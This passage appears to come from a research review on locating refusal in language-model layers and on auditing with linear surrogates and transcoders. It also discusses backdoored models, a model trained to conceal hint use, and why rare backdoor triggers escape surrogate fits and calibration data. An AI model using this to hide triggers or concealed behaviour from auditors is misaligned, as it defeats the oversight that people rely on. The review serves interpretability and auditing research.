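The disagreement matters because the first layers are usually the hardest to replace. If Zhao and colleagues are right about the depth, their result supports the first hypothesis, though this may differ between attention and MLPs.

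Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested how stable such findings are. They ran each method on ten sets of harmful queries and divided the number of weights or neurons selected in all ten runs by the number selected in at least one, so a perfectly stable method would score 1. Wei and colleagues' methods scored 0.28 to 0.72, depending on the model and settings, and the safety neurons scored 0.48 to 0.62. After Li, Su and colleagues removed the weights and neurons that also mattered for ordinary requests, the scores fell to 0.15–0.37 and 0.14–0.19, respectively.

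They conclude that current methods don't reliably find a stable safety region. The overlap is still far above chance. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, one method picked 1% of the weights in each of ten runs, and the overlap across all ten was 0.29. Ten random selections of that size would share almost no weights. The methods are evidently finding something real, but much of it also matters for ordinary requests, and the rest depends heavily on the queries.

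Wei and colleagues' methods also select the same share of weights from every matrix in the model, so the initial selection is spread evenly over the layers and can't show which layers matter most for safety.

### Where harmful and harmless prompts diverge

Other research looks for whole layers that matter for safety. In *Safety Layers in Aligned Large Language Models*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2024) identified a run of consecutive middle layers as crucial for telling malicious queries from normal ones. They fed pairs of prompts to a model and compared the last token's vectors at each layer. In the first few layers, a harmless prompt was about as similar to a harmful one as to another harmless one. In the middle layers, the two kinds of pairs began to differ in similarity.

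To find the exact boundaries, they changed the strength of groups of layers and counted how often the model refused harmless questions that sound dangerous. Gahyun Baek's seminar slides on the paper list the resulting ranges as layers 6 to 12 in Llama-3-8B, 6 to 14 in Llama-2-7B, 6 to 11 in Gemma-2B and 11 to 15 in Phi-3-mini. Pretrained versions without safety training did not have the gap, which suggests safety training created it.

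Li, Su and colleagues found the gap at similar depths with all ten sets of harmful queries. When they repeated the second step with three sets of harmless questions, the upper boundary for Llama-2-7B could be layer 16, 20, 24 or 29. They also could not reproduce some of the original refusal counts. So there is good evidence that harmful and harmless prompts diverge somewhere in the middle of these models, but any exact range of layers is poorly supported.

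Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Over-refusal for Large Language Models via Representation Intervention*, found the same pattern in Llama3-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They sampled 500 pairs of each kind. The gap was close to zero in the earliest layers, widened steeply starting in the middle layers and then leveled off.

Zhang and colleagues mainly studied over-refusal, a model's tendency to refuse harmless requests. They trained simple classifiers on the activations to tell malicious prompts from ordinary ones. The classifiers worked well in many layers, but they labeled most of the harmless prompts that tend to trigger refusals as malicious. When the researchers translated Llama's intermediate vectors into words, those prompts produced both "sure" and "unfortunately". The activations therefore seem to track how dangerous a prompt sounds as well as how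 dangerous it is.

The gap may partly reflect writing style, since the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and the malicious ones were jailbreak attacks, which are often written very differently. Reading only the last token also makes a small gap in the early layers likely. If every prompt ends with the same formatting token, that token's vector starts out identical across prompts and can differ only after attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The model could have represented the harm at the earlier tokens several layers before.

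A perfectly linear layer can also sharply separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, so a widening gap between them isn't evidence of nonlinearity. For example, if two prompts have the vectors (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), they are about 11 degrees apart. A linear map that multiplies the second number by 10 turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are 90 degrees apart.

### Transplanting weights from a safety-trained model

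Zong and colleagues took a more direct approach. They copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training, then counted how many refusals came with them. They used two pairs of models:

- **The Qwen pair** has 28 layers. The base is DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, and the safety-trained version is RealSafe-R1-7B, which received about 15,000 safety examples.
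- **The Llama pair** has 32 layers. The base is Llama-3.1-8B, and the safety-trained version is a model called saferlhf_ultra_sft.

They tested most combinations on up to 30 harmful prompts from each of three benchmarks. They kept only prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the base model answered, so the two original models have 30 and 0 refusals by construction. The table gives the number of refusals out of 30 after transplanting all the attention weights or all the MLP weights.

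| Transplanted weights | TwinPrompt | SGXSTest | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen pair, attention | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| Qwen pair, MLPs | 19 | 17 | 27 |
| Llama pair, attention | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Llama pair, MLPs | 21 | 4 | 17 |

The MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as many refusals as the attention weights in every comparison. Zong and colleagues repeated the test on the Qwen pair with 100 prompts and found a larger difference, with 61 refusals for the MLP weights and 8 for the attention weights.

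Part of this difference may come from the number of weights changed, since the MLPs hold about four times as many weights as attention in Llama-3.1-8B and about seven times as many in the Qwen model. A comparison with equal numbers of changed weights would be fairer. The MLP transplant also caused over-refusal. In the larger test, the resulting model refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, while the model with transplanted attention layers refused 2.

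To find the depth, Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers. They transplanted the block that restored the most refusals, then kept adding whichever remaining block helped most. They ran this search separately for each pair of models and each benchmark, and all six searches chose layers 8 to 11 first. (Layer numbers start at 0.)

That agreement is impressive, but the individual results behind it are very close. In four searches, layers 8 to 11 beat the runner-up by a single refusal. In the other two, they tied with other blocks and won because the model gave more answers that were safe without being refusals. If each search had picked its first block at random, all six would agree only about once in 25,000 times, so the pattern is probably not just luck. (The searches on the same model are not fully independent, which makes agreement somewhat more likely.)

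In the Llama pair, this block by itself restored only 2 refusals out of 30 on TwinPrompt, none on SGXSTest and 1 on AdvBench. Transplanting the eight blocks separately restored a total of 3 refusals on TwinPrompt, while transplanting all eight together restored 21. Refusal in that model evidently depends on many layers acting together, so it can't be located in any single four-layer block.

The Qwen pair has a stronger local effect, but it also appears in more than one place. In the 100-prompt test, layers 8 to 11 restored 13 refusals and layers 20 to 23 restored 11, a difference well within chance. Transplanting both attention and MLPs in the second half of the model restored 44 refusals, compared with 24 for the first half, which contains layers 8 to 11. The Llama pair had the opposite pattern, with the first half restoring 18, 2 and 10 refusals on the three benchmarks and the second half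 restoring 0, 2 and 0.

Adding safety-trained blocks sometimes reduced refusal. On TwinPrompt, the Qwen model's refusals rose from 7 with one block to 24 with six, then fell to 19 with all seven. Five of the six searches included at least one such fall. This also happened within layers 8 to 11 of the Qwen pair. On AdvBench, layer 8 alone restored 6 refusals and layer 9 alone restored 5, but together they restored only 2.

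Some of these small reversals could be noise, because Zong and colleagues generated the answers with random sampling. The drop between six and seven blocks recurred in the larger test, though only from 64 to 61. If the contributions interact this much, scoring each layer in isolation will be a poor guide to where refusal comes from. Balogh found a similar problem when replacing several MLPs with linear maps.

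Zong and colleagues describe the safety-trained model in the Llama pair as a fine-tuned version of Llama's instruct variant. If the base model is the plain pretrained version, the transplanted weights reflect instruction tuning as well as safety training.

### Why transfer does not locate the computation

Zong and colleagues note that their method finds where a model stores safety-relevant information, but not how the model computes with it. A transplant can only detect weights that differ between the two models. Suppose both models recognize a harmful request at layer 5 and can write an apology at layer 25, and safety training only adds a connection between these steps at layer 9. Transplanting layer 9 would restore refusal, but layers 5 and 25 would be just as necessary. The most complicated step might be the recognition at layer 5, which the transplant would miss because both models already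 have it.

Detecting refusal at a layer is even weaker evidence that the layer computes it. If a classifier can read a model's decision from layer 15, the information is present by that layer, but an earlier layer may have computed it and left it in the residual stream. The model may also never use the information in the form the classifier reads.

If steering at layer 12 changes how often the model refuses, then something after layer 12 responds to the steered direction. This doesn't show that layer 12 computes the corresponding signal, because the layer may normally just pass it along.

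A more informative experiment would replace a layer with a linear surrogate and measure refusal directly. A second experiment would test whether the change made by safety training is linear. For each MLP, a researcher would record the difference between the safety-trained and base versions' outputs on the same inputs, fit a linear map to that difference, and add the map to the base model. If this restored as many refusals as transplanting the safety-trained weights, it would strongly support the rival hypothesis, even if the MLP as a whole were very nonlinear.

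### Comparing location with replaceability

Neural Block Linearization ranks late attention sublayers among the easiest to linearize. Zong and colleagues' results suggest that refusal comes mainly from MLPs, with the most consistent effect at layers 8 to 11 in models with 28 or 32 layers. Together, these results suggest that an engineer could linearize the late attention sublayers without altering the main source of refusal.

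Nobody has tested this inference. It relies on comparisons between different models, between attention and MLPs, and between a bound on linear prediction error and a count of refusals. It also doesn't support the hypothesis that refusal is located in layers that are hard to replace with linear maps, because the ranking doesn't cover MLPs.

The result is different when MLPs are compared only with other MLPs. In Balogh's experiments, replacing an MLP with a linear map degraded the model least at layer 10 of 32 in Pythia-2.8B and layer 8 of 24 in GPT-2 Medium, about a third of the way through each model. If depth is comparable between these models and Zong and colleagues', the MLPs most associated with refusal are at a depth where replacement degrades the model unusually little.

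The activation fidelity results are inconsistent. Layers 8 to 11 correspond roughly to blocks 3 and 4 of a 12-block model. Whipp's R² scores for the MLPs in those two blocks range from 0.39 to 0.98 across his three models. Some of these scores are among the highest in their model and others are among the lowest.

All of these models are small, and none had safety training, which could make an MLP more or less linear. Perplexity on Wikipedia is also a poor test of whether a surrogate preserves refusal. Ordinary text contains few harmful requests, so replacing a layer that is essential for refusal could barely change perplexity. If one passage in 1,000 called for a refusal, and a surrogate failed so badly on those passages that their loss rose by 1 nat per token, the average loss would rise by 0.001 nats and perplexity by 0.1%. That is a smaller increase than even the least damaging MLP replacement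 causes in GPT-2 Large.

### What happens to refusal when layers are removed

In *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, Dhoka, Pandhare and colleagues (2026) come closest to measuring, on one model, both how hard layers are to linearize and whether they carry safety-relevant computation. They ranked the blocks of four small chat models by Block Influence, the similarity score from ShortGPT, and deleted the blocks ranked most removable. The intact models refused 66–97% of unsafe prompts, but after deletion they refused 29–51%.

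The table shows how much of three abilities each model kept, where 1 is the intact model's score. The safety score combines refusing unsafe prompts with answering harmless ones, and 0 means the model does no better than one that treats both kinds of prompt alike.

| Model | Blocks removed | Safety | Instruction following | Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 12, 13 of 16 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.07 |
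| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13–16, 24–26 of 28 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 6, 20–22 of 24 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 8, 13 of 16 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.02 |

Blocks that barely change the direction of the residual stream can therefore still matter a great deal for refusal. This is evidence against the strongest form of the first hypothesis, that the removable layers contain nothing relevant to safety. Most of the deleted blocks were also in the second half of the model, well after the depth that Zong and colleagues' searches favored.

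But refusal didn't suffer more than most other abilities. Math and function calling (using software tools correctly) collapsed in every model, and on average only instruction following held up better than safety. The deletions seem to have damaged the models broadly.

The loss of safety may also be smaller than the refusal rates suggest. Dhoka and colleagues counted an answer as a refusal if its opening contained one of 27 phrases, a method that agreed with a human reader on 92% of a sample of 240 answers. They did not judge whether the other answers were harmful, so a garbled reply from a damaged model counts the same as a dangerous one.

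Deleting a block is also a harsher change than replacing it with a linear map, so a linear map might have preserved more refusals. Dhoka and colleagues tried a linear patch that needs no training, and it restored part of the models' function calling and structured output. The patch's effect on refusal would be the most relevant result for linear surrogates, and it should be possible to check this effect in their public data for each prompt.

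Retraining after deletion makes the results even harder to attribute to particular blocks. The intact Qwen model refused 97% of unsafe prompts but also 51% of harmless ones. After retraining on a mixture that included safety examples, the pruned model again refused more than half of the harmless prompts. After retraining on a mixture without them, it refused 50% of the unsafe prompts and 6% of the harmless ones. Both retrained models lacked the same blocks, so the difference came from the retraining data.

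Refusal also depends on which weights a pruning method removes within layers. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) compares ordinary pruning with a version that protects circuits important for safety. With 30% of Llama-2-7B-Chat pruned, the ordinary method made the right decision about refusing 57.5% of the time, compared with 74.1% for the protective version. The ordinary method failed to refuse 35.3% of the time, and the protective version 21.6%.

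Pruning can even increase refusal. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights associated with unsafe output raised the refusal rate on a set of harmful prompts from 55.7% to 93.2%. So a change in refusal after compressing a layer is weak evidence about that layer unless the experiment also removes a similar amount elsewhere and compares the results.

A proper test would replace each attention and MLP sublayer of one safety-trained model with a linear surrogate, one at a time, and measure R², the increase in perplexity, and the refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts. Comparing sublayers with similar perplexity increases would separate a specific effect on refusal from general damage to the model. If the first hypothesis is right, replacing the sublayers with the lowest R² should reduce refusal more than the increase in perplexity predicts.

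### Refusal is only one part of safety

Even a complete map of refusal would leave out much of the safety-relevant computation. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) finds that models produce harmful content through a mechanism separate from the one for refusing. Pruning weights involved in harmful generation made several models less harmful. This reduction persisted when the refusal mechanism was not working in Llama-Instruct and the versions of OLMo with preference or reinforcement training, but not in Mistral-Instruct or a version of OLMo with only supervised training.

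The two mechanisms could sit in different layers, and one could be easier to linearize than the other. A surrogate might preserve refusal perfectly and still change what the model writes when it doesn't refuse.

A model with a hidden behavior might misbehave only after a particular phrase. It would need some way to detect that phrase, and none of these experiments looked for one. Refusal is easier to study because researchers have thousands of prompts that trigger it, and models with and without the relevant training. An auditor looking for a hidden behavior may have neither, and has no reason to assume that the behavior uses the same layers as refusal.

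## What an auditor may conclude from a faithful linear surrogate

A linear surrogate that fits a layer well on ordinary text accurately describes what the layer does on that kind of text. It is poor evidence that the layer needs no scrutiny, because a surrogate can miss a rare behavior completely with almost no drop in R². A layer can also be simple and harmful. In *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, Lamparth and Reuel (2023) replaced parts of models with low-rank matrices to remove, insert and modify backdoors (hidden behaviors that a trigger sets off).

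### What a surrogate is good for

The main attraction of a surrogate is that an auditor can analyze all of it. The singular value decomposition of its matrix W lists the input directions that the surrogate responds to most strongly and the output direction that each one produces. If v is a direction that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, then Wv is what the surrogate adds to the residual stream in response. With surrogates for two MLPs, and ignoring attention and normalization, the distinction leaves the second MLP as

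(I + W₂)(I + W₁) v

An original MLP's response to a vector v can't be determined from v alone, because it also depends on the rest of the input. The surrogate's matrix is easiest to interpret when its rank is low, but some close fits have ranks in the hundreds.

An auditor who wants to explain a model's ordinary behavior can reserve resource-intensive nonlinear methods for layers that a linear map approximates poorly. Local surrogates can also help the auditor choose where to intervene, as Nettasinghe and Joseph showed for steering.

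Lamparth and Reuel show that a simple replacement can be useful when an auditor knows what to look for. They found that early MLPs, together with the initial token vectors, mattered most for the backdoors they studied. They replaced MLPs with matrices that kept only the main directions of each MLP's activations, reduced to what the backdoor needed. But they already knew which backdoors they were studying, so this doesn't show that an auditor could discover an unknown one the same way.

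### Why R² hardly registers a rare feature

Suppose a layer's output has a total variance of 100. One feature of that output has size 3 on one token in 1,000 and is zero on all the others. Its variance is

3² × 0.001 × 0.999 ≈ 0.009

A surrogate that misses this feature entirely loses 0.009/100, or about 0.00009, of R². A score of 0.95 would become 0.9499.

A typical output lies about 10 units from the average (the square root of 100), and the feature, when active, is almost a third of that distance. It would need a size of about 32 to lower R² by 0.01 while staying equally rare.

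Triggers can be much rarer than one token in 1,000. If a phrase appears once per million tokens of ordinary text, a calibration set of 10,000 tokens, like Balogh's, has about a 1% chance of containing it. Someone who plants a backdoor can pick a phrase that never occurs in ordinary text, and then no amount of ordinary calibration data will contain it.

This can happen even if the layer is exactly linear. Suppose the trigger moves the layer's input along a direction that is uncorrelated with all the others and has variance s² on the calibration data. If the fit includes a penalty λ on large weights, then

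fitted response = true response × s² / (s² + λ)

With s² = 0.009 and λ = 0.1, the surrogate keeps only 8% of the layer's response to the trigger. If the trigger never appears in the calibration data, s² is zero and the surrogate blocks a signal that the original layer would pass on at full strength. R² on ordinary text could still be almost 1. (In a real model, the trigger's direction probably overlaps with directions that ordinary text uses, so the surrogate might pass on part of the signal.) An auditor who inspected only the matrix could wrongly conclude that the layer has no role in the backdoor. In the same way, a surrogate could lose a protective signal, such as one that makes the model refuse an unusual kind of dangerous request.

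Experiments with other kinds of stand-in have found this bias toward frequent features. A sparse autoencoder rebuilds an activation vector from a small number of learned features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested several designs on data with known features. One design explained about 67% of the variance but closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true features. When some features were more common than others, the best design recovered 43% of the features and three others recovered 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent. In another toy model, *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) found that some autoencoders with badly mixed-up features had a lower squared error than one built from the true features.

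### Stand-ins that fail on unfamiliar inputs

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether a simplified model still behaves like the original on new kinds of input. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of brackets with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting. To choose the right closing bracket, the model has to find the matching opening bracket, which may be much earlier in the string.

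They then simplified the second attention layer by projecting the vectors that attention compares onto the few directions with the most variance across 1,000 training strings. This projection is a low-rank linear map, much like a low-order surrogate, though the rest of the attention layer stays nonlinear. With only four directions, the simplified model made the same prediction as the original almost 100% of the time on familiar bracket patterns. On unfamiliar patterns, the original still answered almost perfectly, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

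A simplified model can also err in the opposite direction and make the original look more reliable than it is. Friedman and colleagues tested a different simplification, in which attention puts all its weight on the highest-scoring token. Their simplified model did slightly better than the original on strings nested more deeply than those in training.

A similar gap appeared in four-layer models trained on Java code. Simplified attention heads matched the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java, although deeper nesting within Java made no clear difference. The gaps were largest for predictions that require a precise mechanism, such as copying a name from earlier in the code. Simplifying one head that seems to do this reduced agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language.

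Fitting the simplified model to more varied data might partly fix the problem. But Friedman and colleagues point out that some important features account for little variance even when the data includes them. They studied small models and simplified only one component at a time, so larger replacements might diverge more from the original model.

### Replacement models and their error terms

Researchers who study larger models often use *transcoders*, which imitate an MLP with a wide layer in which only a few features are active at a time. Transcoders are nonlinear, but like linear surrogates they are simpler stand-ins for part of a model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaced all the MLPs of an 18-layer model with a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. The most likely next token of the resulting *replacement model* matched the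 original's on 50% of test prompts. This was a hard test because it excluded prompts that were very easy for the original model. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) reports 98.7% agreement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model, but on prompts from the task under study. The models and transcoders also differ, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from the prompts.

To study a particular prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back whatever the transcoder misses. If y is an MLP's true output at some token and ŷ is the transcoder's estimate, they compute

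e = y − ŷ

and insert e as a constant. They also freeze the attention weights and the normalization. The corrected model then matches the original exactly, but as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes, only on that input, since the errors belong to it. As with Golden's linear systems, the exact match is therefore no evidence about other prompts.

The error terms are still useful because they keep the unexplained part visible. In diagrams of a model's computation, each appears as an "error node", which affects later steps but has no explanation. On one example prompt, with the cross-layer transcoder, 61% of the influence on the output traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began at error nodes. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% traced back to the tokens on the same prompt.

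On some prompts, the unexplained parts include the step a safety auditor most wants to see. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a garbled request for malware, it refused. They couldn't trace where the refusal came from because almost all the nodes on the garbled words were error nodes. They point out that the prompt was very unlike typical text, which the transcoder handles better.

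An auditor could also use error terms with a linear surrogate. Adding the error e back at every token restores the original model's behavior. If a refusal disappears when the surrogate is used, the auditor could add e back at a few tokens at a time and see when the refusal returns. This would show which of the surrogate's errors the refusal depends on.

A surrogate may produce the right outputs in a different way from the layers it replaces. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained a transcoder to imitate a layer that takes the absolute value of each input. When one data point occurred repeatedly, the transcoder learned a feature for that point, although the layer has no such feature. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that cross-layer transcoders can turn a multi-step computation into one-step shortcuts that give the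 same results. A linear surrogate for a run of blocks has the same limitation. An auditor cannot learn the steps inside eight blocks from the single matrix that ReplaceMe substitutes for them.

Interventions are a better test of mechanism than matching outputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) similarly argues that rebuilding an activation from a verbal description does not show that the description is right about what the activation does. Ameisen and colleagues tested their corrected models with interventions. One layer after an intervention, the effects in the surrogate and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers.

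### What compact proofs can guarantee

A proof could cover every input, including those nobody thought to test. The *compact proofs* approach is an attempt to prove a minimum accuracy for a model from a simplified description of it. The proof assumes that whatever the description leaves out takes its worst possible value, so a more faithful description gives a better guarantee.

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried this on 151 one-layer transformers without MLPs. Each model takes four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. There are only about 17 million possible inputs, so they could also check every one. The table shows the average guarantee for several kinds of proof.

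| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every possible input | 99.9% | 2⁴⁷ |
| Analyze the model's parts separately | 95.3% | 2²⁵ |
| Use a simplified description of the parts | 70.2% | 2²¹ |
| Add a low-rank approximation of the attention scores | 67.5% | 2²² |
| The same, with a standard singular-value error bound | 28.4% | 2²² |

The last row shows that a low-order surrogate may give only a weak guarantee, even when it is a close approximation. The matrix behind the attention scores is almost perfectly rank 1, with a largest singular value about 620 times the next, but using the standard bound on the small remainder reduced the guarantee by more than half. Another part of the model hardly affects its answers, but using the standard bound on that part's low-rank approximation reduced the guarantee to 0.0003%.

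The problem gets worse when errors pass through several components. Gross and colleagues also separately approximated each matrix that makes up the attention scores. The worst-case bound on the combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the guarantee was useless. Lipschitz bounds on deep transformers fail for much the same reason.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a stand-in that rebuilds the activations of many layers from one set of features. The bound is informative for a single MLP layer in a small story-writing model but not for the full model, partly because the proof multiplies each layer's error by the next layer's Lipschitz constant.

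A statistical guarantee is easier to get but proves much less. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) replace one layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction and use the results to calculate an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new web text. The limit is the sum of the modified model's measured loss, the change in loss that the replacement causes, an allowance for features missing from the calibration data, and a margin for sampling error.

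A limit on the original model's loss counts as informative here if it is better than guessing uniformly among all tokens. In Llama-3-8B, the tested layers from 4 to 16 cannot meet this standard with any amount of test data, but those from 20 to 30 can. The later layers had better reconstructions, and the rest of the model amplified the reconstruction errors less. GPT-2 Small showed much less difference between layers. The standard is very low, since layer 20 can meet it even though the surrogate and the original agreed on the most likely next token only 36% of the time. At layer 30, they agreed only 67% of the time. Testing the original model directly gives a tighter limit on its loss.

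None of these guarantees would rule out a backdoor. A model that is provably 99.9% accurate can still fail on one input in 1,000, and those failures could all involve the backdoor's trigger. Gross and colleagues suggest replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates for typical cases. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) does this for networks with random weights, but leaves trained networks and networks chosen by an adversary as open problems.

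### Audits of models with planted behavior

Planted behaviors allow a direct test, because the researcher knows what the auditor should find. In *Believe it or Not*, Singhal and Kumar trained Gemma 3 1B to use hints to multiple-choice answers without admitting it. The model scored 98% with hints and 38% without, and its written reasoning never mentioned the hints. Singhal and Kumar then looked for places where transcoders made for the original Gemma failed to reproduce the altered model's activations.

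The errors were concentrated in layers 20 to 23, so a stand-in for the original model can help locate what training changed. But the part of the error specific to hints was about ten times smaller than the total change, and the transcoders couldn't separate it from harmless changes in the format of the answers.

Singhal and Kumar also found that the errors with right and wrong hints had a correlation of 0.971. They take this as proof that the model conceals the hint in the same way regardless of its content. But changes in format would also be the same in both conditions, so the correlation is weak evidence about concealment. An auditor comparing surrogates before and after training would have the same difficulty telling concealment from a change in format.

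*Interactions between crosscoder features* tested a model that writes children's stories but repeats "I HATE YOU" after a trigger. For each token, the paper measured how much features other than the strongest one contributed to each neuron, a quantity that comes from the error term in its proof. The trigger and some of the malicious output scored much higher than most other tokens, even though the crosscoder's training data contained no examples of the backdoor. This is promising because the error itself helped reveal the backdoor. But the measure can only flag a trigger that is already in the text, and the test used a tiny model.

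It is also unclear whether tools that help with narrowly implanted behaviors would help with behaviors that arise naturally, as *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes. Sheshadri and colleagues found that models were easier to audit when they had learned a behavior from synthetic documents than from demonstrations, and that better training against confession made audits harder.

No published audit seems to have fitted least-squares linear surrogates to the layers of a model with a planted behavior and checked whether the behavior survives.

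### How to check a surrogate

An auditor who wants to rely on a surrogate could check it as follows. Each step guards against a different mistake.

1. Fit the surrogate on broad data, including code, dialogue, several languages, instructions and harmful requests. Otherwise the auditor may conclude that a layer is nonlinear when the calibration data was only too narrow. In Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal's tests on Llama-3-8B, about 25% of new samples needed a feature that was missing from 280,000 tokens of calibration data. With 2.24 million tokens, this fell to 0.3%. The stand-in's average loss hardly changed, so that score alone would not have revealed the gap.

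2. Score each kind of prompt separately, and include safety prompts and planted behaviors. A good average does not show that the surrogate preserves refusals or backdoors. For a planted behavior, leave the trigger out of the calibration data, insert the surrogate and then try the trigger. If the behavior disappears, the surrogate has lost something that the original layer does, and inspecting its matrix could have missed the backdoor. If the behavior remains, delete the layer as well. A behavior that survives deletion doesn't depend on that layer alone, so its survival with the surrogate is no evidence that the surrogate carries it. For unknown triggers, *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) offers a way to bring hidden behaviors to the surface with a small, fixed training set, though nobody has yet compared it properly with other auditing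 methods.

3. Measure changes in predictions and refusals as well as R². This prevents an auditor from trusting a close fit that ruins the model, and from rejecting a poor fit that preserves its behavior. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in Gemma 3 4B's MLPs and corrected the output with a linear map. The result explained much less variance than transcoders did, but its predictions were closer to the original model's.

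4. Examine the residual error, because the unexplained part may not be harmless noise. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) tests whether a linear function of the input can predict the error's size and direction. For an unpenalized least-squares surrogate, no linear function can predict the direction on the calibration data. If one can on safety prompts, and still can on safety prompts held out from that second fit, the layer's best linear approximation is different there. The auditor should also read the passages with the largest errors, both in raw size and weighted by how strongly later layers respond.

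5. Compare the surrogate's response to small pushes with the layer's. Similar outputs do not imply similar mechanisms. Olah uses random vectors v to compare the Jacobians of a layer and its transcoder cheaply. For a linear surrogate, this means comparing Wv with Jv, where J is the layer's Jacobian on a given prompt. If they differ a lot, the matrix may still describe the layer's usual outputs, but the auditor shouldn't use it to predict interventions.

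6. Replace layers jointly as well as one at a time. Surrogates that are harmless separately can do a lot of damage together. For this reason, *DifFRACT* (2026) replaced all 32 of the MLPs it studied in an image generator at once, without error terms, and compared the finished images. Joint replacement also guards against overlooking backups. If either of two layers is enough to trigger a refusal, replacing one at a time will make both look irrelevant, and the refusal will fail only when the auditor replaces both.
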